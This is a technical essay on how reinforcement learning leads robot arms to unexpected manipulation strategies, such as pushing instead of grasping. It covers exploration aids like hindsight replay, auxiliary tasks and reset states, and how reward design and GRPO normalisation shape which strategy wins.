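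*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the two possibilities by defining a model's *capability boundary* as the set of problems it would solve at least once in unlimited attempts. Training expands capability if the trained model solves a problem outside the original model's boundary, and improves efficiency if it solves a problem inside that boundary more reliably. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) argues that, in models that combine vision and language, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can do more than amplify existing behaviour, contrary to what it describes as the prevailing view. It reports spatial problems on which the original model had effectively no valid solutions however often it tried.

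Under a strict reading of the definition, almost any new strategy, including pushcut, would count as an improvement in efficiency, because OpenVLA-OFT gives every action token some probability, however small, and with unlimited attempts would eventually push the can into place. It is more useful to ask how many attempts that would take, which someone could estimate by running the imitation-trained model on the can task a few thousand times and counting the pushes. Li and colleagues report no such count, so the push could have been a one-in-a-hundred accident that training made common, or something so rare that training had to assemble it from smaller pieces of behavior.

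Li, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test for success in general. For each of 32 combinations of task and starting position, they sampled up to 256 attempts from π0 trained by imitation alone and up to 256 from π0 after reinforcement learning. The model with reinforcement learning needed far fewer attempts to produce a success, but the gap between the models narrowed as the number of attempts grew. They conclude that success is often latent in the imitation-trained model but hard to bring out.

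They also measured how much of the range of possible solutions each model covered, and the model trained with reinforcement learning covered more when attempts were few. But they defined that range as the successes the *imitation-trained* model had produced in 256 attempts, so a strategy outside that set, as pushcut might be, would not count.

### How often it pushes, and how fast

The evidence for pushcut is a set of pictures from Li and colleagues, which show a grasp before reinforcement learning and a push after it, both for the can task and for placing A to the right of B. They do not report how many of the 100 test scenes ended in a push, or when in training pushing began. The can model might push every time it succeeds, or only when the can is in a convenient spot.

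The study describes pushing as the more efficient solution, which is plausible because the robot doesn't have to close and open its gripper. But the study doesn't report times, step counts or distances for each method. It gives an average of 151 steps for the can task, with grasps and pushes combined.

The reward also did not depend on speed, so long as the robot finished within the limit of 200, 400 or 800 steps, depending on the task. *PolicyTrim* addresses this by adding a separate reward for using fewer steps. The first version of the study stated that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviours, but the published version omits that sentence. Pushing could have spread simply because it failed less often than grasping. The imitation-trained model failed at the can task 72% of the time, which left plenty of room for a cruder method to do better.

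### Later reports

No independent reproduction of pushcut seems to have appeared by late 2026. Later work mostly measures success, or how much a robot's attempts differ from one another. *ProcVLM* (2026), for example, uses the can task again, with OpenVLA-OFT and the same family of training algorithm, but rewards the robot for progress predicted by a trained model. It compares reward models by the success rates they produce, which don't distinguish carrying the can from pushing it.

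Some results look at first like evidence against pushcut. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object after it had imitated a single demonstration. Using a video-analysis network to compare the robot's attempts, they found that the attempts grew steadily more alike while success levelled off too early, which they call "action mode collapse". Training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked about as well as training on all of them, and much better than training on an ordinary batch of 512.

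Their remedy is to sort the demonstrations into six groups by behaviour, label each group, and have the model practise under different labels. Average success on LIBERO rose from 96.8% to 98.2%. The method makes the robot explore more of what people showed it, whereas pushcut was not in the demonstrations.

Li, Liu and colleagues also found that attempts grew more alike overall, but the successful ones became more varied, even as the success rate rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5. Kong and colleagues did not report successes separately, so the two findings are compatible. Both are also compatible with pushcut, since a robot that gave up grasping and always pushed would become more uniform. The paths that Li, Liu and colleagues illustrate take different routes through space, which is a smaller difference than that between a grasp and a push.

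A robot can also depart from its demonstrations under other kinds of training. The model in *VLA-JEPA* (2026) reopens its gripper and tries again after a failed grasp, although robot data rarely include demonstrations of this. Li and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation when they say that imitation "merely replicates" what it has seen.

*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA to imitate 30 demonstrations per task, freezes it, and then trains a small second network to correct its movements. In simulation, the corrections raised average success over five tasks from 7.6 to 17.2 out of 20. They point towards the goal when the VLA's own movement is off course, and contribute less when it is on course. The reward was dense and came in stages. For moving a cube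 into a bowl, the stages were reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. A robot that pushed the cube all the way would miss the rewards for grasping and carrying, whereas SimpleVLA-RL gives the same reward whether the robot pushes or grasps.

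## How does a robot reach its first successes?

Suppose that random motion completes an assembly task once in a million episodes. At 15 seconds an episode, a single robot would have to work for about 174 days without a break to make a million attempts. With 64,000 simulations running side by side, about 16 rounds are enough. (That is an average. A little over a third of the time, 16 rounds would still produce no success.)

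Running more simulations at once shortens the wait for a first success by a fixed factor, but the wait multiplies with each extra step in the task. If a task requires five steps in sequence, and random motion has a 1% chance of completing each, the robot will succeed about once in ten billion episodes. The 64,000 simulations would then need about 156,000 rounds to produce one success. The robot might learn little from that success, because PPO, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues use, discards each batch of experience after a few updates.

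Demonstrations make a first success more likely by giving the robot a method to start from. Researchers who don't want to supply a method can change the target after an attempt, give the robot easier tasks to practise, or start it closer to completing the task. Each of these approaches makes some strategies easier to find than others.

### Replaying a miss as a hit

Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight experience replay* in 2017. Their example is a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, so the player can still learn from it.

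FetchPush suits this idea because the target's coordinates are an input to the policy but don't affect the physics. Suppose the target lies 20 cm to the left of the block. The untrained gripper knocks the block 12 cm to the right, where it stays for the rest of the episode. Every step earns −1, and the discounted return is −31.8, the same as for any other failure.

The algorithm stores each of the 50 steps in a memory called a replay buffer, recording the state, target, action, reward and next state. It then stores a second copy of the episode, with the block's final position as the target and the rewards recalculated to match. Plappert and colleagues set a tolerance of 5 cm, so the reward in this copy is −1 until the block comes within that distance of its final position and 0 from then on. If that takes 20 steps, the return is −16.6.

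A second network, the critic, trains on both copies to predict the return of an action, given the state and the target. The algorithm adjusts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. The two copies contain the same swing with different results, so the critic can learn to predict a higher return for that swing when the target is on the right than when it is on the left. After many episodes the block has stopped in many places, and the policy can reach targets that it has never hit before.

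The training algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions the robot took for another purpose. PPO is not off-policy, which is one reason the recent large-scale work relies on other remedies.

Hindsight also works only if the gripper hits the block. If the gripper misses, the replacement target is the block's original position, and the robot learns only that an untouched block stays still. But the gripper is far more likely to hit the block by chance than to push it to a particular spot.

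Adding hindsight let the algorithm handle 50 switches in the toy problem instead of 13, and let the simulated arm learn pushing, sliding and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried replacing hindsight with a bonus for reaching rarely visited positions, but the arm then made only some progress on sliding and none on the other two tasks.

The choice of replacement targets mattered too. The best version replayed each step using four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same episode as targets, and it was the only one that came close to mastering the sliding task. With more than eight, too little of the replayed experience included the real targets.

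Picking a box up was harder because the target was in the air, where random motion almost never puts a box. Andrychowicz and colleagues recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the training episodes from it. A footnote in their 2017 paper reports that training later worked without the recorded state if some targets were on the table and others in the air. *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore overstates the problem when it cites the use of that state as evidence that hindsight cannot teach pick-and-place on its own. Its more general point, that hindsight helps less when the goal is very different from anything random motion achieves, still holds. For example, a robot that randomly pushes a nut around a table can use hindsight to learn to move nuts around tables, but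 threading one onto a bolt is a very different task.

The replacement target in hindsight relabeling is only a position, so it gives the robot no information about how to move the block, and a shove, a roll and a lucky bounce are equally good training examples. The early examples come from the arm's random movements, which mostly knock the block about. The trained policies' mixture of pushing and rolling is consistent with this, although the locked fingers had already ruled out grasping, the main alternative.

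### Practising something easier

A robot that can't yet lift a block may still learn to move it. Riedmiller and colleagues use this in a method called *scheduled auxiliary control*. The designer adds several auxiliary tasks to the main one, each with its own simple reward, such as one for moving any object. The robot learns a separate policy for each task, and a scheduler switches between them during an episode, every 150 steps in the original experiments.

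Switching between policies helps because one policy can leave the arm in a useful place for the next. After a successful "move object", for example, the gripper is near the object, where a "lift" policy is much more likely to get its first reward. The algorithm also scores every step under every reward, so an accidental lift during a push helps to train the lifting policy.

The scheduler can choose tasks at random or learn which choices lead to success in the main task. The learned version picks a task with probability proportional to

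exp(R / η)

where R is the average return in the main task after that choice, and η controls how strongly the scheduler prefers the better choices. A smaller η means a stronger preference.

Hertweck and colleagues made the auxiliary tasks more general by rewarding changes in sensor readings. For a reading z, one form of the reward is

r = α (z_now − z_before) / (z_max − z_min)

with α = 1 to reward an increase and α = −1 to reward a decrease. A camera image first has to become a single number. The program picks out the pixels that match the block's colour and averages their horizontal or vertical position. The robot can then earn reward by making the coloured patch move left, right, up or down in the picture, and the program does not need to know that the patch is a block.

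In one experiment, robots used auxiliary tasks to help them learn to lift a block. The main reward was 1 only if the touch sensor was on while the gripper was at least 15 cm up. In simulation, 64 robots collected experience in parallel. They first interacted with the block after about 500 episodes per robot and lifted it deliberately after about 2,000. Without auxiliary tasks, they never learned to lift. On a single physical arm, the whole process took about 9,000 episodes, or six days.

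The physical arm began by pushing the block around. It then learned to move the block to the sides of its basket, where it first detected touch between its fingers, and soon afterwards it could grasp and lift. It probably moved the block to the sides because it was rewarded for shifting the coloured patch, which is furthest left or right there. A wall also stops a block from sliding away from the fingers, so these rewards may have led the robot to its grasp even though they don't refer to walls or grasping.

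Auxiliary rewards can also teach the robot useless behaviour. When Hertweck and colleagues rewarded changes in the right direction without penalising changes in the wrong one, the robot moved its gripper back and forth in front of the camera, hiding and revealing the block. In another test, where much of the background was the same colour as the block, the robot covered pixels of that colour with its arm and never learned to handle the block.

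The insertion experiment by Vezzani and colleagues shows how practice tasks can lead to a strategy that nobody rewarded. The six practice tasks were reaching the peg, opening the fingers, grasping, lifting, pushing the peg near the hole, and lining up its long axis. A robot that switches from lifting to opening its fingers drops the peg. They do not say how the first useful drop happened, but their scheduler would have produced drops regularly, long before the robot had learned that dropping the peg could be useful.

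The researchers also tried adding the six rewards and the insertion reward into a single score. With a related algorithm and no scheduler, the robot learned to reach the peg and push it towards the hole, but got no further. This comparison changes several things at once, but it suggests the rewards helped mainly because the robot practised earning each one separately.

After the first few successes, the next ones come much sooner. When Vezzani and colleagues gave their second policy the data from the first run, it inserted the peg after about 500 episodes instead of 5,000.

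A designer can avoid naming tasks altogether by paying the robot a bonus for exploring, but the choice of bonus still matters. Dai and colleagues compare two kinds using a box on a table. A curiosity bonus rewards results that the robot predicts badly, so it should encourage knocking the box onto the floor, which leads to plenty of unfamiliar states. They prefer *empowerment*, which measures how much the robot's action a determines what happens next to the objects:

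I(a; s′ | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s′, s)

Here s is the current state, s′ the next state of the objects, and H a measure of uncertainty. Empowerment is high when the robot acts in varied ways and an observer could infer each action from how the box moved. Pushing and lifting both score well. The contrast between the floor and the lift is an intuition, not a measured result, but in simulated lifting and pick-and-place tasks, robots learned better with this method than with other exploration bonuses. The method still needed some curiosity at the start, because a robot that hasn't touched anything has no examples for estimating empowerment.

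### Starting with the task half done

A simulator can place a peg halfway into its hole and begin the episode there. Yin and colleagues built their method, OmniReset, around such starting states. The designer specifies the object to move, its goal positions and the area where the robot may work, and a program then generates the starting states.

It first runs a *grasp sampler*, which calculates 1,000 feasible ways for the gripper to hold the object. It then puts the object in its finished position and applies small random forces to dislodge it, which gives a range of nearly finished positions. From these it builds four families of reset states.

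| Family | Where the object starts | Where the gripper starts |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | On the table, in varied poses | Anywhere in the work area |
| Near the object | On the table, in varied poses | Close to one of the 1,000 grasps, open or closed |
| Grasped | In the air, anywhere in the work area | Holding the object in one of the 1,000 grasps |
| Near the goal | Slightly dislodged from its finished position | Close to one of the 1,000 grasps, open or closed |

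The program throws out states in which objects overlap or the simulation becomes unstable, and training draws from the rest at random.

Starting some simulations near the goal makes early successes much more common. If a quarter of 64,000 simulations start there, and random motion completes the task in one in ten of those, the first round would contain about 1,600 successes.

These successes make other states valuable. Once the policy can finish inserting a peg that is nearly in place, any action that brings a peg to that position has a high predicted return. The policy therefore learns to insert a peg that it is already holding, then to pick one up and insert it. Yin and colleagues saw their policies learn in this order, backwards from the goal, although the training did not impose it. Earlier methods had often imposed the order by gradually moving the starting states away from the goal.

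On the full tasks, with the object loose on the table, the policies inserted a peg in 95% of simulated attempts, screwed in a table leg in 94% and inserted a drawer in 90%. Three comparison methods, each given 100 successful demonstrations, did much worse when the objects could start anywhere on the table. On the table-leg task, policies trained with fewer parallel simulations made progress from states near the goal but fell short when the leg started on the table.

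The drawer and table-leg policies both trained on all four families of states, including thousands with the object already in the gripper. The drawer policy still never takes a stable grasp. It flips the drawer over, repeatedly if necessary, and then pushes it into the cabinet. The table-leg policy does grasp the leg, and it improves its grasp by pressing the leg against the tabletop.

This was not a sparse reward. The robot received 1 for success, and the reward also contained two dense terms:

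0.1 × (1 − tanh(d / σ)) for bringing the gripper close to the object, and

0.05 × (exp(−e_pos / σ) + exp(−e_rot / σ)) for bringing the object close to its goal.

Here d is the distance from gripper to object, e_pos and e_rot are the object's errors in position and angle, and σ sets how quickly the reward decreases with distance. Neither term requires a grasp, so the robot could receive reward from both while flipping and pushing the drawer.

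Yin and colleagues report that moderate changes to the weights made little difference, and they attribute the learning to the variety of starting states. But their published ablations don't remove the dense terms; they vary the number of simulations and the range of grasps. Zhang and colleagues later used similar reset states without either dense term, and their arm still learned to regrasp parts and turn them against the board. Such strategies can therefore appear without the dense terms, though nobody has shown this for the drawer.

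*A Balanced Data Diet* most clearly tests which starting states matter. It trained an arm to put a rod in a hole, using a reward that gave no credit for progress. The arm started from three families of states, called near-goal, reaching and grasped, and the study then left out one family at a time, with three training runs each. Without the near-goal states, the success rate was 0%, so in this task those states supplied the first successes. Without the reaching states, the robot succeeded at least 99% of the time from the remaining starts. Without the grasped states, one of the three runs collapsed and the other two did well.

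### Choosing which starts to practise

At any moment during training, most reset states are a poor use of time. The policy already succeeds from some of them and has no chance from others. *A Balanced Data Diet* deals with this through *success guided sampling*, which keeps a record of recent results from each state and spends more practice where the results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues use a version in which the probability of choosing a reset state is proportional to

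ε + √(p(1 − p))

where p is the policy's recent success rate from that state and ε is a small positive number. A state with p = 0.5 has a weight of 0.5, ignoring ε. At p = 0.02 and at p = 0.98 the weight is 0.14, so the robot practises from a state of either kind less than a third as often.

The square root is the standard deviation of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is zero when every attempt has the same outcome, and a success-or-failure reward then gives the algorithm no differences between attempts to learn from. An earlier method used p(1 − p) without the square root, which concentrates practice more sharply on states with success rates near one half. The ε ensures that even states with no successes are sometimes sampled. Without it, they would never be tried again, and the algorithm could not detect that the policy had since become good enough to solve them.

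Zhang and colleagues start every success rate at zero, so all states are equally likely to be chosen for practice at first. A state near the goal then produces a success or two, and its weight jumps. At a success rate of 0.01, the weight is already about 0.1. As the policy learns to succeed from these states, their weight falls and practice moves on to states a little further from the goal.

Guided sampling of reset states makes a large difference on hard tasks and little on easy ones. With about a million parallel simulations, *A Balanced Data Diet* reports 70% success at threading a nut onto a bolt, compared with 6% for uniform sampling. On putting a rod in a hole, guided sampling worked with 32,000 simulations while uniform sampling had 0% success, but both reached about 98% with 256,000. For the 20 assembly tasks, Zhang and colleagues report 97.4% success with guided sampling and 84.3%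 without it.

Guided sampling might also affect which strategies appear. A half-trained policy sometimes succeeds when the peg starts in an awkward grip, so guided sampling gives the robot extra practice from such starts. This would favour recovery manoeuvres such as dropping and regrasping the peg. The comparison between the two samplers covers only success rates, so it can't confirm this.

Training on many tasks together can also help a robot reach its first successes. The shared assembly policy learned to pick up the smallest parts, which the separate policies had failed to do, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that experience with the other parts helped. If so, an arm that first learns to grip a 16 mm rod is much more likely to pick up a 4 mm one. Joint training took 410 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), compared with about 16,100 for the 20 separate policies combined.

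### What the reset states give away

The assembly arm's reset states also contain a good deal of human knowledge, so it is only partly true that nobody specified its skills. Starting with a partly inserted peg exposes the training algorithm to the last stage of the job. A grasp sampler supplies sensible finger positions that the robot would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

Some of this knowledge is specific to the task. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, the program places each part somewhere along its assembly path, which for a nut means turning while moving along the bolt. The designers also chose a grasp point for each task. The robot therefore begins many episodes with the nut correctly threaded on the bolt and the gripper around it.

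The simulated physics can also help. Yin and colleagues gave the gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100, at which almost any squeeze holds an object firmly. *A Balanced Data Diet* found that this allowed physically implausible grasps and looked for the lowest value that still worked. Training from scratch was stable at 2, but not at 0.5, 1 or 1.5. More realistic friction would have made the first successful grasp much harder to find.

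Yin and colleagues reply that they "do not order or connect the states in any graph structure", and that the states contain no information about how to move from one to another. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point and add that the policy never receives a label for its current stage. The drawer result supports them, since instructions that included "now grasp it" would have produced a robot that grasps.

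The reply is right about the order of the states and the movements between them, since a reset state is a snapshot and can't contain a tap or a flip. But a well-chosen set of snapshots can leave the robot only short movements to discover. For example, the arm is stuck when it holds the peg by the middle. If the policy has already practised picking up a peg from the table and inserting one held near one end, letting go puts the robot in a situation it can already handle. It still has to discover that dropping the peg is worthwhile, but that is much easier than discovering the whole manoeuvre through random motion.

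The choice of snapshots also limits what the robot is likely to find. When Yin and colleagues narrowed the range of grasps for the table leg, the policy learned more slowly and succeeded less often. They acknowledge that the sampler can miss good grasps on objects with complicated shapes, and that tasks for two arms or many-fingered hands would be harder to cover. In those cases the robot would have to find more grasps by chance.

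## Why does training settle on a strategy the designer did not picture?

After its first few successes, a robot may have several methods that sometimes work, such as nudging a can towards a pot or grasping the can and carrying it. Further training changes how often the robot tries each one. The method it ends up using most may not be the one the designer would prefer, because the reward often leaves out the designer's reasons for preferring a method. For example, a person carries an open can upright so that it doesn't spill, but a reward that depends only on the can's position is no higher when the can stays upright.

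### Many routes to the same reward

A success test divides states into those that count as finished and those that don't, and every way of reaching a finished state earns the same reward.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that when a language model receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is always right gets the maximum score whether it uses one solution every time, all the solutions equally often, or any other mixture. The same argument applies to a robot with two methods that always succeed.

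Real methods fail sometimes, take different amounts of time and often incur small penalties. If the robot gets a single reward of 1 on finishing, the value of a method is roughly

V = q × γᵀ − effort

where q is its chance of success, T the number of steps it takes, γ the discount factor, and "effort" the total of any penalties for moving. (Dense terms, if there are any, also count, and can change which method is best.) A method also has to turn up during exploration before training can favour it.

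The relevant q is the success rate during training, when the robot's actions are partly random. A grasp may need the fingers to be within a centimetre of the right place, while a push with the side of the gripper can work with a larger error. Li and colleagues made their robot's actions more random during practice, which may have made grasping fail more often than pushing and so helped to produce pushcut, though nobody has tested this.

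### When a faster method beats a more reliable one

Discounting can favour the less reliable of two methods when it is faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the discount factor γ is 0.99, a push succeeds 80% of the time and takes 40 steps, and a grasp succeeds 90% of the time and takes 90 steps.

Push: 0.8 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.54

Grasp: 0.9 × 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.36

The push has a clearly higher expected discounted return than the grasp, and this would hold even if the push succeeded only 55% of the time. The result depends heavily on the discount factor γ. Above about 0.998, the grasp has the higher return, because waiting another 50 steps then reduces the return less than the push's extra failures do.

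A designer may choose γ to make training stable without thinking of it as a choice between pushing and grasping. The number of actions per second matters too. If the robot acts twice as often and γ stays at 0.99, both methods take twice as many steps, and the push's value rises from about 1.5 times the grasp's to 2.4 times.

FetchPush, the block-pushing task, favours speed even more strongly, because every step before the block arrives earns −1. With a discount factor of 0.98, the return is about 15.2 higher if the block arrives after 20 steps than if it never arrives, but only about 4.1 higher if it arrives after 40. A method that takes 20 steps but fails 70% of the time therefore has a higher expected return than one that always succeeds in 40.

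Farama explains that the task also continues after the block arrives, so the robot loses reward again if the block slides out of the target area. A hard shove that sends the block through the target earns very little. In the assembly tasks, by contrast, the episode ends as soon as the part is in place, so the reward doesn't depend on what would have happened next.

Penalties for effort favour different methods. Zhang and colleagues subtract

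c × (‖action‖² + ‖joint speed‖² + ‖joint torque‖²)

at every step, where c is a small constant that is the same for all tasks. They intend this to favour smooth, low-effort movement that would be safer on a physical arm. Because the terms are squared, moving twice as fast costs four times as much per step in the speed term. The movement takes half as many steps, so the total for that term doubles. Discounting rewards haste and this penalty discourages it, and the best speed depends on the balance between them.

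A penalty for effort can also stop a robot from learning at all. If success earns a reward of 1, but an attempt succeeds only 1% of the time and incurs 0.02 in penalties, the average return is negative, so the robot does better by barely moving. Starting some episodes close to the goal helps, because success from those states is likely enough for the expected reward to exceed the penalty.

Yin and colleagues penalise large actions, fast joint movements and abrupt changes between actions. They also subtract 100 if the robot enters an invalid or unsafe state. Success earns a reward of 1, so a method with a 1% chance of entering such a state incurs an average penalty equal to that reward. These penalties can rule out some ways of moving the object without specifying how to move it.

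### Comparing attempts in a group

The can-pushing model learned through the group comparison described earlier, called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the robot makes eight attempts. It pushes twice and succeeds both times, and it grasps six times and succeeds once. Three of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each success scores +1.29 and each failure −0.77.

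| Method | Attempts | Successes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 2 | 2 | +2.58 |
| Grasp | 6 | 1 | −2.58 |

The update makes pushing more likely and grasping less likely, although a successful push and a successful grasp receive the same reward. The five failed grasps outweigh the one that worked, and grasping had more chances to fail because it was the robot's usual method.

With only eight attempts, this could easily be luck. If each method worked half the time, both pushes would still succeed in a quarter of such groups. Training averages over many groups, so a misleading one usually does little harm, but a few early on can matter.

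Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. When only one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt scores +2.65, about twice as much as each success in the example above. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of language models, describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When a robot succeeds only once in a difficult scene, training strongly reinforces whichever method it used.

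### Speed without a reward for speed

GRPO's scores have no discount factor or per-step penalty, so a can that arrives at step 40 and one that arrives at step 190 both score 1. Shorter methods can still gain an advantage, but only indirectly.

Training favors shorter methods partly because an attempt that runs out of time counts as a failure. A longer method also has more chances to go wrong. If the robot had a 0.2% chance of a ruinous slip at each step, it would get through 40 steps about 92% of the time and 90 steps about 84% of the time.

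Averaging creates a less obvious preference. The training formula that Li and colleagues give divides each attempt's contribution by the number of actions in it, so each action in a long attempt gets a smaller share of the score than one in a short attempt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that short successes therefore get larger updates, while long failures are penalized less.

The effect could be large at the moment when a robot commits itself to one method. In the example above, suppose that successful pushes take 40 steps, the successful grasp takes 90, and failed attempts run to a limit of 200. The weight on that early choice is then

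Push: 2 × 1.29 / 40 ≈ +0.065

Grasp: 1.29 / 90 − 5 × 0.77 / 200 ≈ −0.005

Pushing still gains, mostly because its successes are short. Grasping hardly loses anything, because each failure is spread over 200 steps.

When the study removed both divisions, by length and by standard deviation, its language model's wrong answers were much shorter. The study also found the division by length in five popular open-source training libraries, including the one Li and colleagues built their system on, and suggests that programmers may have carried it over from an earlier stage of language-model training. No one seems to have measured how dividing by length affects a robot's choice of method.

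### Why early luck matters

Even when two methods work equally well, the robot may try one more often than the other. It learns from its own attempts, so the method it tries more often gets more updates. If those updates are positive, the robot uses that method even more.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this for a simplified learner that picks directly from a list of outcomes. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

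rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The probability p multiplies the advantage a, so a common outcome can gain on a rare one even when the rare one is better.

Treat each method as an outcome and use its success rate as its reward. Suppose a robot grasps in 70% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those. It has recently begun to push in 5% of its attempts, and pushing always works. The other 25% are useless movements. The average success rate is 47%, which gives

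Grasp: 0.70 × (0.60 − 0.47) ≈ 0.091

Push: 0.05 × (1.00 − 0.47) ≈ 0.027

Grasping extends its lead over pushing, although pushing is much more reliable, because training at this stage mainly displaces useless movements. As these disappear, the average success rate rises towards 60%, grasping stops being better than average, and pushing begins to catch up. A better method discovered late can therefore still become the main strategy, but only if the robot keeps trying it.

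Training may not settle on an unexpected strategy, because it can lose strategies that it rarely samples. Lochab and colleagues show that a strategy is at risk once its probability is far below 1/K, where K is the number of attempts in a group. In a group of eight, a strategy with a 5% probability appears at least once about a third of the time, while one with a 0.1% probability appears in fewer than one group in a hundred. When a strategy is absent, it gets no updates of its own, and its probability falls as other strategies become more likely.

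One test of the whole process used a very small learner with 20 possible answers, three of them correct. When one correct answer started with a higher probability than the other two, even by a modest margin, it became dominant in all five runs. When all three started with equal probability, one still became dominant in every run, but it was one answer in three of the runs and each of the other two in one run.

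Encouraging randomness does not necessarily keep a policy from settling on one strategy. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy on a grid with several equally good regions. Even with a bonus for varied actions, the policy put most of its probability on one region. They recovered all the good regions by dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group, which makes rare successes worth more. Applying this method to pushing and grasping would require a program that can distinguish them, because both end with the can in the same place.

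These experiments involve small artificial problems, language models and the design of molecules. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) comes closer to robotics, with a toy control task in which several goals earn equal reward. The original policy reached all of them. With one training method, the policy immediately collapsed to a single goal, and with another it ended up reaching only some of them. The study's method limits how far training can move the policy. A tight limit preserved the variety but held back improvement, while a loose one again led to a single goal. Li and colleagues removed a similar restraint from their training, which made it easier for a new strategy to become common and for an old one to disappear.

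Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is too strong for a robot with several reliable methods. Training favours the common method only when some attempts fail. If every attempt succeeds, the advantages are zero and the mixture stops changing, apart from any effect of penalties or discounting. A robot that learns from a range of starts may also need more than one method. Zhou and Held's gripper kept two ways of picking up a box and used one or the other depending on how the box lay. Wang, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer*, describe a similar need in the Real Robot Challenge, a contest in which a three-fingered robot has to switch between methods such as pushing, cradling and pinching a cube as its target position changes.

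A robot does not always end up relying only on the first method it learns. Vezzani and colleagues' arm switched from poking its peg to dropping it, and Vargas and colleagues' robot kept punching after it also learned to throw.

Large training runs may also preserve rare methods. With 256,000 simulations, a manoeuvre that the robot tries once in a thousand episodes appears about 256 times in each round. All those attempts update the same network, so a success from one starting state can make the manoeuvre more likely from similar ones. This could partly explain why the assembly arm has so many odd ways of handling parts.

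### Different runs, different strategies

If early luck matters, training the same robot again should sometimes produce a different strategy. Yin and colleagues found that policies could behave very differently when they changed only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Some, but not all, of the policies trained to insert a peg learned to drop it above the hole and catch it again at a better angle.

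Yin and colleagues included dense terms in their reward, so their result doesn't show how much runs vary when the reward is purely sparse. They also don't report how many seeds led to each strategy. A simple experiment would be to train the assembly policy 20 times and count how many versions tap the M4 nut. If all 20 did, tapping would probably be the easiest or most reliable method for that gripper. If only three did, chance would have played a large part in why the published policy taps.

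Designers can select again after training. Yin and colleagues trained several policies, added random errors to their actions, and kept the policy that succeeded most often. This test favours strategies that tolerate imprecision, so catching a falling peg is at a disadvantage even if it works almost every time in simulation without those errors.

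## Why not write the strategy down, or reward each step towards it?

A designer who doesn't want to leave the method to training can program it by hand, as engineers have long done in factories, or keep reinforcement learning but reward progress as well as success. Both approaches work on some tasks but have difficulty with the kinds of contact that produced the strategies described so far.

### Programming the method by hand

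Zhang and colleagues list what an engineer usually needs to assemble parts without learning. A planner works out the order of the parts, so that one doesn't block the next. Fixtures hold each part in a known position, and special tooling helps the gripper hold it. Motion and force routines handle standard manoeuvres, such as lowering a peg until it touches the surface and then searching for the hole. The engineer also tunes a controller that sets how stiffly the arm resists when contact pushes it off course. The arm must be stiff enough to push the part into place, but too much stiffness can jam it.

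Lian, Kelch and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Off-The-Shelf Solutions to Robotic Assembly Tasks*, tried commercial products on the NIST boards. These included controllers that combine force and motion, and software that locates parts by matching patterns in two or three dimensions. They also put together a complete system that accomplished the tasks in their study, so conventional engineering can do this kind of work. But they complained that the products needed experts to set up, applied to a narrow range of tasks, worked poorly together and were expensive. The products also had no awareness of the surrounding scene and could not recover from errors.

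Contact causes the most trouble when the robot has to recover from an error. A nut can tilt on its bolt, jam, or start with its threads crossed, and a part can slip in the gripper. An engineer can write a check and a remedy for each of these. But if a task has six stages and each can end in four ways, only one of them good, there are 18 possible single-stage failures and 4,096 combinations of outcomes. A sensible program avoids handling most of the combinations separately by checking where the part is now and going back to an earlier stage. It still has to recognise each situation and apply a remedy that works there, and the right remedy often depends on friction, which varies from part to part.

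"Tap one side until the nut advances" is an easy instruction to write for moving the M4 nut along its bolt, but a program also needs to specify where the fingertip lands, how fast it moves, how far it follows through and what to do if the nut tips. It would also have to detect very small movements. A full turn moves the nut 0.7 mm along a standard M4 thread, so a tap that turns it by 20 degrees moves it only about 0.04 mm.

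It is still possible to write such skills by hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites decades of planning methods for rolling, sliding, pivoting, tumbling and even tapping objects. These methods calculate a movement from exact models of the hand and the object. Most then carry it out without checking the result along the way, so an error in the model can ruin the attempt. Methods that use touch sensors can correct mistakes during the movement, but they still need a reasonable model of how the robot moves. So roboticists had thought of tapping long before a policy learned it. The hard part is making it reliable for one particular nut, and then finding and perfecting whatever the other 19 parts need.

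### Where a written routine is still better

An engineer who puts in that effort gets a program that people can read. They can find the line that limits the downward force, estimate how long each cycle will take, and trace a fault to a particular rule. Some controllers also come with a proof that the arm will stay stable or keep its force below a limit, if the assumptions about the robot and its surroundings hold.

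The evidence that a learned policy works is mostly statistical. A success rate of 98.2% means about one failure in every 55 attempts, and an engineer can't predict which attempt will fail by reading the numbers in the network. At that rate, a factory that fits 1,000 parts a day would have about 18 failures a day.

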